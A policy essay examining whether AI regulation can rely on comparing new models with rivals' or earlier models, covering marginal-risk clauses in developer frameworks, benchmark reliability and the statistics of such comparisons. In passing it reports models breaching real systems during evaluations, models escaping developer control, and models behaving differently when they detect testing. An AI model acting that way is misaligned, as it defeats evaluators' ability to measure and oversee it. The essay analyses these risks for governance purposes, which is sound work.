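A company that compares a new model with its own earlier one has the records of both. Some rules instead compare the new model with a rival's, or with the market as a whole. The EU Code lets a provider cite another company's model as a safe reference model only if the provider has nearly complete access to that model, but other comparisons with rivals require much less information.

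### A bar that rivals can raise

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", but the underlying test is relative. Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The bar therefore rises whenever any company releases a stronger model, and a provider's existing model could fall below it without having changed.

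The fixed number limits this effect. The Act presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, however far the frontier has moved since. The moving definition matters more for models below the number, which the Commission can designate individually. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Commission must consider seven criteria, including benchmark results, training data and the number of users. It can also designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of a model with high-impact capabilities, so a very widely used model might qualify even if it is behind the frontier.

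This comparison determines only which companies have duties. A company the definition covers must still assess its own model's risks. Comparison with a rival's model is more contentious when it reduces a covered company's duties.

### Weaker than a model anyone can download

Commitment 6 of the EU Code requires providers to protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. In Zacherl's edition, a model is exempt if it is "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download. This is probably because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. The free model will also stay available, because people who downloaded it can keep their copies even if its developer withdraws it.

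The exemption excludes a model that merely equals the downloadable one, but it doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. A model could be weaker overall but better at designing toxins, which might make it worth stealing. The Code's rule on similarly safe models avoids this problem by requiring a separate comparison for each risk.

The exemption applies even if nobody has assessed the downloadable model. This hardly matters for theft, because a dangerous free model makes a weaker stolen one less useful whether or not anyone has examined it. But the exemption covers the whole commitment, including protection against tampering, and an intruder who secretly altered a model that thousands of businesses rely on could do great harm even if a better model were free. The exemption's scope also depends on the developers most willing to publish parameters, because each stronger model they publish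 can exempt more models from the security rules.

### Marginal risk in the developers' own rules

A marginal risk argument holds that a model adds little danger because comparable models are already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines marginal risk more broadly, as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. It contrasts this approach with that of most mature safety-critical industries, which use criteria set in advance to judge the risk that remains after safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all allow marginal risk arguments, but under different conditions.

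Google's rule is the least demanding because it attaches no extra condition to the comparison. Once a model is capable enough that people could misuse it to cause severe harm, Google decides whether the model's safeguards have reduced the risk enough for release. Google considers, among other things, what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google expects the marginal risk of releasing its own to be low.

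Google leaves other public models off the corresponding list for models that could automate AI research. The difference makes sense because a would-be attacker can switch to a rival's model, whereas a similar model elsewhere does not reduce the harm if Google's own model escapes its control. For security, however, Google may in every category accept protection that matches what other models with similar capabilities have.

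OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also:

- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledge the change
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

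Critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). A less conspicuous passage may matter as much. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether any model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on public evidence about rivals' safeguards. As written, the framework does not apply the conditions above to that decision, so a rival's poor safeguards could influence an ordinary release without any public acknowledgement.

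The clause may not be in the rewritten framework, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says will take a broader approach.

Anthropic's current policy has the most detailed conditions. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

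Under version 3.4, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, even if its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal risk argument, it must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report, but the board and the company's oversight trust must also approve it if the marginal risk argument plays a major role.

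### When the danger is already available

Suppose anyone can download a model that helps novices make a biological weapon, and a second company withholds an equally capable one. Withholding the second model prevents very little harm, because a malicious novice can use the first, but the second company's customers lose all of the model's legitimate uses. Anthropic adds that responsible developers who stopped developing models would lose their ability to do safety research.

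The argument is sound if the rival's model is equally good at the dangerous task, if the same people can get it, and if it will stay available. Downloadable models are most likely to meet the last condition, because a company that runs its model on its own servers could withdraw the model or improve its safeguards next month.

Such a company might refuse to do either because the second company has since released an equal model. Each could correctly say that withdrawing its own model would achieve little while the other's remained available, although together they would be responsible for the whole danger. Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but risks from a competitor's hosted model are often avoidable if both companies act.

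If a rival will release an equal model in six months, releasing one now adds six months of danger. Anthropic's required comparison covers future models as well as current ones, so the company could take into account a model that a rival has not yet released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a temporary "defender's window", in which people can use AI to find and fix security flaws before similar offensive capabilities become widely available. If such a window exists, even a short delay in the spread of those capabilities is valuable.

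The argument also works much better for misuse than for accidents. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Neither company's breaches made the other's less harmful. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and putting its largest planned run on hold, without making either step depend on its rivals.

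### How small additions add up

Suppose each developer's model, considered alone, has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total risk depends on how much the individual risks overlap.

| Number of developers | Complete overlap | Half the risk overlaps | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 10.5% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 19.0% | 33.2% |

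With complete overlap, the same attackers would cause the same catastrophe with whichever model was available, so extra models add no risk. With no overlap, each model can cause a catastrophe independently, for instance by escaping its developer's control. In the middle column, half of each model's risk is of the first kind and half of the second.

If the risks are independent, the twentieth developer raises the total chance of a catastrophe from 31.9% to 33.2%, even though no developer has exceeded a 2% limit. The twentieth developer can truthfully claim to have added only 1.4 percentage points, and every earlier developer could have made a similar claim.

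A relative margin can hide the growth even better. Suppose the industry starts with a total risk of 1% a year, and each new release may raise the existing total by up to a tenth. If six developers release four models each and all use the full margin, the total reaches 9.8%. The first release adds 0.1 percentage points and the last adds 0.9, because the permitted increase grows with the total. This is chained comparison across an industry, and it's harder to notice because no single company makes all the steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites Alaga and Chen's warning of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which shifting baselines let absolute risk rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

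Developers also have a financial reason to accept too much risk. A company keeps the revenue from its own release but bears only part of the harm if a catastrophe follows. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competing AI companies, calls this the "hazard externality" and separates it from the effects of impatience and of the race to be first. Even a company that estimated its marginal risk accurately could therefore release a model whose expected harm to everyone exceeded its benefits.

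The size of this effect depends on the model's assumptions, including how likely a catastrophe is. The same paper describes a study by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities made it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This is a practical problem for any agreement that requires each company to know what its rivals have built.

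### What a company can know about its rival

A device manufacturer may cite a competitor's product as its predicate without seeing the competitor's full file. It can read the public summary, buy the product and test it against its own. If the FDA has cleared the competitor's device, the agency's reviewers also have the original submission, including confidential data that the applicant can't see.

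An AI developer making a marginal risk argument usually has no such reviewer. OpenAI's framework relies on public evidence about rivals' safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. A developer can test a rival's chatbot with dangerous questions, but it cannot see whether the rival monitors suspicious accounts and bans them. In Europe the AI Office should be better able to check, because it receives Model Reports from several developers.

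A patient needs only one artificial knee per leg, so a second company's equally safe implant mostly replaces the first company's, and total harm stays about the same. AI models can replace each other in this way when the harm comes from misuse, but not when it comes from accidents.

Under Anthropic's policy, a lack of information about competitors weakens the duty to delay development more than it weakens the case for continuing. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it, the company commits to delaying development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it commits to matching their protection and to delaying until it does. If the evidence is unclear, neither commitment applies, although Anthropic may still choose to pause. When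 it argues for continuing on the basis of marginal risk, it has to report what it knows about competitors, but the policy doesn't state a minimum level of evidence.

### Does it help if someone has assessed the rival's model?

One possible fix is to let a company cite a competitor's model only if that model has had a full assessment. This would rule out models that nobody has examined and prevent chains of comparisons from one company's model to another's.

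Requiring a full assessment of the rival's model would not be enough, because a company may be especially tempted to argue that the danger already exists when the assessment finds the rival's risks unacceptable. The rule would have to require a favourable assessment, which would bring it close to the Code's safe reference model. A company with an equally capable and equally protected model would then have real evidence of safety and would hardly need the marginal risk argument. Even under that rule, ten models with independent risks of 2% could each pass and together create a risk of 18.3%.

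OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the other developer also allows a large drop in safeguards when the other developer's are weak. Suppose two careful companies block 99% of dangerous requests and a careless one blocks 50%. Both careful companies could drop to 51% and still be more protective than the careless one. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests to each careful company, 490 would succeed instead of 10. OpenAI's separate condition on overall risk should prevent such a large reduction, but OpenAI decides whether an increase in risk is meaningful, and a series of small reductions could pass.

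When developers measure a model against a fixed baseline, a competitor's new release cannot make it look less dangerous. OpenAI judges whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same year. The baseline for Anthropic's threshold on help with novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. However, both companies can take current rivals into account when they then decide which safeguards to require or whether to go ahead.

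An absolute limit would cover that decision too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that each framework should define the maximum risk its provider will accept and commit the provider to pausing if it cannot achieve enough control. But a limit for each company does not limit the total risk. To keep ten developers' separate risks below 5% in total, each would have to be about 0.5%, and an eleventh developer could enter only if the others reduced theirs. Someone would also have to add up the estimates, which is difficult while developers measure risk against different baselines.

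No company can impose such a limit on its competitors. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. OpenAI wants developers to act collectively and governments to intervene. Google notes that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. These are good reasons for common rules, but they do not show that a particular company's marginal risk is low today.

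Comparison with a competitor can also raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. If Anthropic overestimates the safeguard, it may waste some effort, but its own models will be no less protected.

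## Can the difference between two AI models be measured well enough?

A relative trigger works only if someone can measure the gap between a new model and its comparator. Developers mostly measure this gap with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that a program can usually grade. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that people seldom check properly whether a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that of eight benchmarks it had reviewed, it had verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to assess the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

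### Equal scores, unequal work

Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied in November 2026. Epoch also gave both models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, and that none of the six models in the study met the standard. A trigger based on the index would have treated the two models as roughly equal.

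The size of the gap is uncertain. The October round had only 11 tasks, and if the November round was about as small, two or three bad results could account for most of the 17 points. The previous versions of the two models tied at 65% in October.

Still, there are good reasons to expect benchmark scores to diverge from performance on real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the tests. In the October round, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that needed judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A test that checked only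 whether the code ran would have missed this mistake.

Epoch's tasks are harmless office work, so the gap is not evidence that Fable would be better at helping someone make a weapon. But a serious cyberattack or laboratory project is also a long job with many chances to misread a result, and equal benchmark scores are weak evidence that two models would do it equally well.

A different set of realistic tasks can also reverse how models rank. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it poor at software engineering.

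### When a test runs out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. When Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems with known answers, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points there, so a rule that requires a five-point margin would never trigger, however much better that model is at mathematics.

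The same thing has happened to tests of dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have read about the older ones during training. Either way, the new version leaves room to measure improvement. But an older model's score on the original test can't be used as a baseline for the new one, so someone has to run the older model on the new version too.

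Harder tests are also expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks. Having two specialists do each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Test-makers already skip some of this timing. The evaluation group METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the set described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and it used estimates for the rest.

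### A jump between neighbouring releases

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company network. The network has strong defences, and its designers did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, broke in on every completed run, as did GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

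The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company's network might therefore have been harder to attack. These conditions matter less for comparing Sol with Astra if both models had the same advantages.

Broader measures showed a much smaller step from Sol to Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Sol scored 162 on Epoch's index and Astra scored 166. The security company Irregular tested both models on separate hacking skills and found mostly modest differences.

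| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index (not a percentage) | 162 | 166 |
| Irregular: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy: completed runs that succeeded | None | All |

Yet Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a sharp rise in overall cyber capability. Small gains on single tasks can produce a large gain on a long one. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about once in 200 attempts. If its success rate on each step rises to 99%, it completes the attack 61% of the time. In a real attack, a model can go back and retry a failed step, so one failure need not end the attack, but a nine-point gain on short tasks may still make a large difference.

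A relative trigger could have caught this jump. Astra would have exceeded a five-point margin on two of Irregular's three separate skills, though by only one point on network attacks, where Sol had little room left to improve. OpenAI's absolute threshold also worked. OpenAI had rated Sol "High" for cyber capability and announced before Astra's release that it could not rule out the higher "Critical" level. Comparisons that excuse a model from oversight assume that a model slightly ahead of a safe one is only slightly more dangerous, and the jump casts more doubt on that assumption than on relative triggers.

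Irregular also reported that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A few weeks later, the same model broke into the institute's hardened network on every attempt. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", and their set-ups differed. A regulator with only one of the two reports could have judged Astra's lead over Sol quite differently depending on which report it was.

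### Why one scale is not enough

Anthropic's former fourfold rule used effective compute, which makes sense as a measure if more training raises all of a model's abilities roughly together. But developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Two models with the same effective compute can therefore have very different strengths.

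An overall score can hide a model's lead in a particular skill. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index but trailed it by 167 to 164 on software engineering. If Astra had been the comparator and Fable the new model, a rule based on the full index would have excused Fable as the weaker model, despite its lead in software engineering, a skill that matters a great deal for automating AI research.

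The scores can change. Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166 on 23 October, two points higher than in Lee's comparison, perhaps because Epoch had added new results. That difference is as large as the lead Lee reported for Astra.

Separate scales for fields such as biology and cyberattacks would help, but each field also contains several abilities. The AI Security Institute's pre-2025 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reported that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area did not show that the model was weak in the others. Irregular's results fit this, since Astra improved at exploiting flaws but hardly at all at evading detection. The Frontier Model Forum says that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may not show up on existing benchmarks. It advises developers to ask experts whether the new ability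 changes the risk, even when the model's scores are lower than before.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to numerical margins. Lewis argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't show how far apart they are, because a point does not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. A degree of temperature, by contrast, is the same size anywhere on a thermometer. If Lewis is right, a five-point margin might allow an enormous gain at one level and forbid a trivial one at another. Developers would have to calibrate the margin separately for each test and score range, using evidence from full assessments.

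### How fast progress fills a margin

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest and hardest tasks.

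At this rate the horizon grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. A rule that requires a full assessment every six months, as Anthropic's did until February 2026, would allow the horizon to roughly triple between assessments, for example from about 8 hours to 27.

The doubling time depends on the tasks used to measure it, so regulators can't treat it as a settled number. In January 2026 METR calculated the trend since 2024 and got a doubling time of 109 days with its old set of tasks and 89 days with an expanded set. Over six months, that is a 3.2-fold rise with the old set and a 4.2-fold rise with the expanded one. A regulator who wanted to allow no more than a fourfold rise would have found a six-month interval acceptable with the old set but too long with the expanded one.

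The pace can also change after a regulator has chosen an interval. METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If the true figure is two, a six-month interval now allows as much progress as a year did before.

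Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Access to the redacted evidence alone would not have settled the question, because researchers at Anthropic and METR were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

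### The model changes after the assessment

A test score measures a model together with the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, when the ARC Prize Foundation ran it with its standard software. With an adapter for the provider's own system, the same model scored 99.9%, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). This 37-point difference is much larger than most gaps between neighbouring releases. If a developer assesses a model with weak software and a customer later connects it to better software, the resulting system may have abilities that nobody assessed.

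The measured difference between two models can also depend on how long the tester lets them run. Longer runs use more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. In the Zero Energy test, which had no tight time limit, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100%. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded at least half the time.

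A score can also understate progress if it leaves out the time taken. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, about seven points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 75 for Sol.

The AI Security Institute's early lessons list changes after release that might call for new tests. Some are the developer's own decisions, such as adding web search, fine-tuning a model for a special field or letting customers do their own fine-tuning. Others are made by outsiders, such as a programmer who publishes a better framework for running models as agents. A trigger that applies only to new releases would miss these outside changes. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for such improvements or treating an assessment as valid for a limited time.

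Better tools also make it unclear which score to use for the comparator. Suppose a model scored 50 at its full assessment and scores 65 with today's tools, while a new model scores 68 with the same tools. The new model is only three points ahead of its comparator, but it is 18 points above the level that the assessors examined. A fair comparison of the two models requires the 65, but judging whether the old assessment still covers the new model requires the 50. A trigger with a five-point margin would apply to the new model if measured from 50 but not from 65, so the rule would have to specify which score counts.

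Developers often continue training a model between its assessment and its release. Some have explored assessing an earlier snapshot and then using automated measures to confirm that the final version stays close to it, which is a form of relative assessment over weeks. In April 2025 the Forum judged these techniques "not yet reliable" and reported that developers therefore made cautious estimates of how much a model might still change.

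Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. If two models do this to different degrees, part of the difference between their scores will come from this behaviour rather than from their abilities.

### How many questions does a two-point margin need?

Even a perfectly valid benchmark has random error, because a model might score slightly higher or lower on another set of questions. Suppose a rule excuses a new model if its true score is within two percentage points of its comparator's, and both models answer about 80% of questions correctly. The developer has to show with 95% confidence that the difference is less than two points in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of succeeding if the models are equally good.

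If the two models answer separate sets of questions, the variance of the difference on one question each is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. The number of questions for each model is then

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.32 / 0.02² ≈ 8,400.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, and the 1.28 from the 80% chance of staying inside both limits.

The developer can manage with far fewer questions by giving both models the same ones. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong then contribute to the difference. If these make up 10% of the questions, and each model is right on half of them, 0.10 replaces 0.32 in the formula and about 2,600 questions are enough.

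| Design of the test | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Separate questions for each model | 8,400 per model |
| Same questions, models disagree on 20% | 5,300 |
| Same questions, models disagree on 10% | 2,600 |
| Same questions, models disagree on 10%, new model truly one point better | 7,800 |

The last row is the most realistic, since developers intend a new model to be better. A model one point ahead should be excused under this rule, but proving that it qualifies takes three times as many questions as it would for an equal model, because the true difference is closer to the limit.

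Many of the most informative tests are far smaller. Kan and colleagues used 206 tasks, and METR's expanded set had 228. Suppose two models had the same overall score on 228 equally weighted tasks but had different results on 10% of them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores would extend about four points in each direction, too wide to excuse a new model from oversight on the grounds that it gained less than two points. A rule that triggered oversight only after a statistically significant gain would detect a true two-point gain only about one time in six. Running each task repeatedly reduces the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from the testers' choice of tasks.

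Large differences between models can be detected with little data. A model that succeeded in 76% of attempts would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in 11 out of 11. The Zero Energy runs are therefore enough to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a model that always fails, but not from one that succeeds 90% of the time. Developers can build short automated tests with thousands of questions, but long, realistic tasks are expensive, so the tests that best resemble real danger can usually detect only large differences.

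### When comparison is easier

Supporters of relative triggers can fairly reply that absolute measurement has all these problems too, and that comparison removes some of them. A badly worded question or a grading mistake may lower both models' scores equally, in which case subtracting one score from the other cancels the error.

How much comparing two models helps depends on how much of the error they share. Suppose their benchmark scores have a shared error with a standard deviation of five points, and each score also has a separate error of two points. The typical error in a single score is 5.4 points, but the error in the difference is only 2.8, because the shared part cancels. If the shared error is two points and the separate errors are five, the typical error in a single score is still 5.4 points, but the error in the difference is 7.1. The difference is more accurate than a single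 score only when the shared error makes up more than half of the variance in each score's error.

Comparing scores task by task can reveal a difference that two separate estimates hide. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes under the old software (confidence interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes under the new (39 to 150), so the two estimates looked indistinguishable. But the task-by-task comparison, which removed the uncertainty about which tasks were hard, showed that o3 had done significantly better under the old software.

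But only two of the five models did significantly better under the old software. The choice of software did not affect all the models' scores equally, so its effect would not fully cancel in a comparison between o3 and one of the other three.

Estimates for closely related models should share more of their errors than estimates for distant ones. METR changed its tasks in January and re-estimated several unchanged models, which allows a rough check. Claude Opus 4.5 had 3.4 times the time horizon of Claude Opus 4 on the old tasks and 3.2 times on the new ones. GPT-5 had 16 times the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. These are only two pairs, and the ratio for o3 and GPT-5, which are also fairly close, rose from 1.5 to 1.8. Still, the figures suggest that a fixed original model becomes a poor baseline as frontier models advance beyond it.

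Comparison is therefore most reliable when one developer runs two related models on the same tasks, with the same software and effort, on a test that neither has saturated. It is less reliable when the scores come from different developers, who, the Forum warns, run and score the same benchmark in different ways. A comparison also fails if one model has seen the test questions in training or refuses dangerous questions more often than the other. The Forum advises developers to check for both problems and to compare models at similar stages of development.

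The comparator also has to be available for testing. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier set, partly because some were no longer public. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a new release late or not at all. A developer can keep its old models, but an outside evaluator depends on the developer to provide them.

Lewis's argument also gives some support to comparing models. If benchmarks can rank models but can't measure the distances between them, a rule triggered whenever a new model is better is easier to justify than one triggered only when it is four times better. But the first rule would apply to nearly every new flagship model, so it would save little work.

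An error that affects two models equally cancels out when they are compared, but it remains in the comparator's own assessment. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 80, and the test understates every model's score by ten points. The comparator scores 65 and the new model 69. The four-point difference is correct and within a five-point margin, so the new model passes. Its true score is 79, one point below the danger level, but the developer believes it is 11 points below.

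## Which design of relative trigger would avoid the failures seen in devices?

Some fixes proposed for device clearance would suit AI models, but others would need changes because models differ from devices in ways that affect how reliable comparisons are.

### How models differ from devices

FDA reviewers start by checking that a new device has the same intended use as its predicate. The maker of a knee implant can state that use in one sentence, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't, because customers use the same model to write software, translate contracts and ask about chemistry. Every model would pass the check if the intended use were "answering questions", and every improved model would fail if it were a list of everything the model can do. An AI rule therefore has to compare models by the harm they could do, and someone has to decide which kinds of harm to include.

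Faulty hip implants injure patients one at a time, so a registry can count the injuries. Some AI harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, are similar. But the worst may be rare and very large. A model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 95% chance of causing none in its first six months. Regulators can therefore learn little about the most serious dangers from a clean record, and more from near misses such as the Hugging Face breach.

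Hosted models, which run on the developer's own servers, are much easier to withdraw than implants. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and Fortune (2026) reported that it did so that evening. The government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fable 5 was then widely available again, but only US organisations approved by the government could use Mythos 5.

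Surgeons would need years to remove a faulty implant from every patient, whereas a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, so a regulator can accept somewhat more risk with the model. But the episode also shows the limits of withdrawal. Anthropic had launched the models only days earlier, and it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of one narrow way around its safeguards. A hosted model can therefore reach a great many people before anyone finds a fault, and its developer will probably dispute a decision to withdraw it. Anthropic's customers could still use older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. This is a practical reason to keep a fully assessed comparator in service, so that customers can go back to it if its successor has to be withdrawn.

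Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters, or weights. In Zacherl's edition, the EU Code reflects this by ending a provider's duty to protect a model's weights against theft once the provider makes them public. If a regulator wrongly excuses a downloadable model from a full assessment, later tests can reveal the mistake but not undo it. A developer should therefore need much stronger evidence of similarity to publish a model's weights than to offer the same model from its own servers.

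### How European railways use comparison

European railway companies also compare new systems with old ones, under stricter conditions than device manufacturers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies when a company changes part of a railway, for instance by installing new signalling. If the change is significant, the company must identify the hazards and show that it has controlled each one. It can follow a recognised code of practice, estimate the risk directly or compare the new system with a "reference system". To qualify, a reference system must:

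- have a record in use that shows an acceptable level of safety
- still qualify for approval today in the country concerned
- have similar functions and connections to other systems
- operate in similar conditions and surroundings

The requirement that the reference system would still qualify today is the most useful one for AI. The European Railway Agency's *Guide for the application of the CSM Regulation* (2022), which explains an earlier version of the rule, notes that a reference system may fail this test because its technology is out of date. A device predicate only has to be legally on the market. Under the railway test, the FDA would have required a check that each device from 1976 could pass a modern review before it was used to justify a new one.

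"Proven in use" is harder to apply to AI. The UK rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, warns in its *Guidance on the CSM RA* (2018) that a service record alone is unlikely to prove the safety of a system that must almost never fail. For electronic systems whose failure could directly kill many people, the railway rule allows no more than one failure per billion operating hours. To show this from experience with 95% confidence, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 10,000 units running day and night for 34 years. The regulator therefore also wants evidence of sound engineering. An AI comparator would likewise need a full assessment in addition to a good record.

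A required period of use would also make the comparator older. If a developer releases a model every three months and a comparator needs six months of use, the comparator will always be at least two releases old. At the rate of progress METR reported in November, the new model's time horizon would be about 3.2 times the comparator's, which would use up most of a fourfold margin.

### Counting every change since the last full assessment

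The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009) required railway companies to consider the total of all changes to the same part of the railway since its last full risk process, rather than judge each small change in isolation. The current rule, which replaced it, keeps this test, and the Office of Rail and Road adds that a company may not split a significant change into small ones to avoid the process. An AI rule could adopt this anchored comparison by measuring every new model against the last one that had a full assessment.

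The amount of testing depends on the margin and the pace of progress. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a margin of 4 leads to a full assessment about every seven months, and a margin of 2 leads to one about every three and a half months. If each assessment takes a month, the narrower margin keeps testers busy for more than a quarter of the year on a single line of models.

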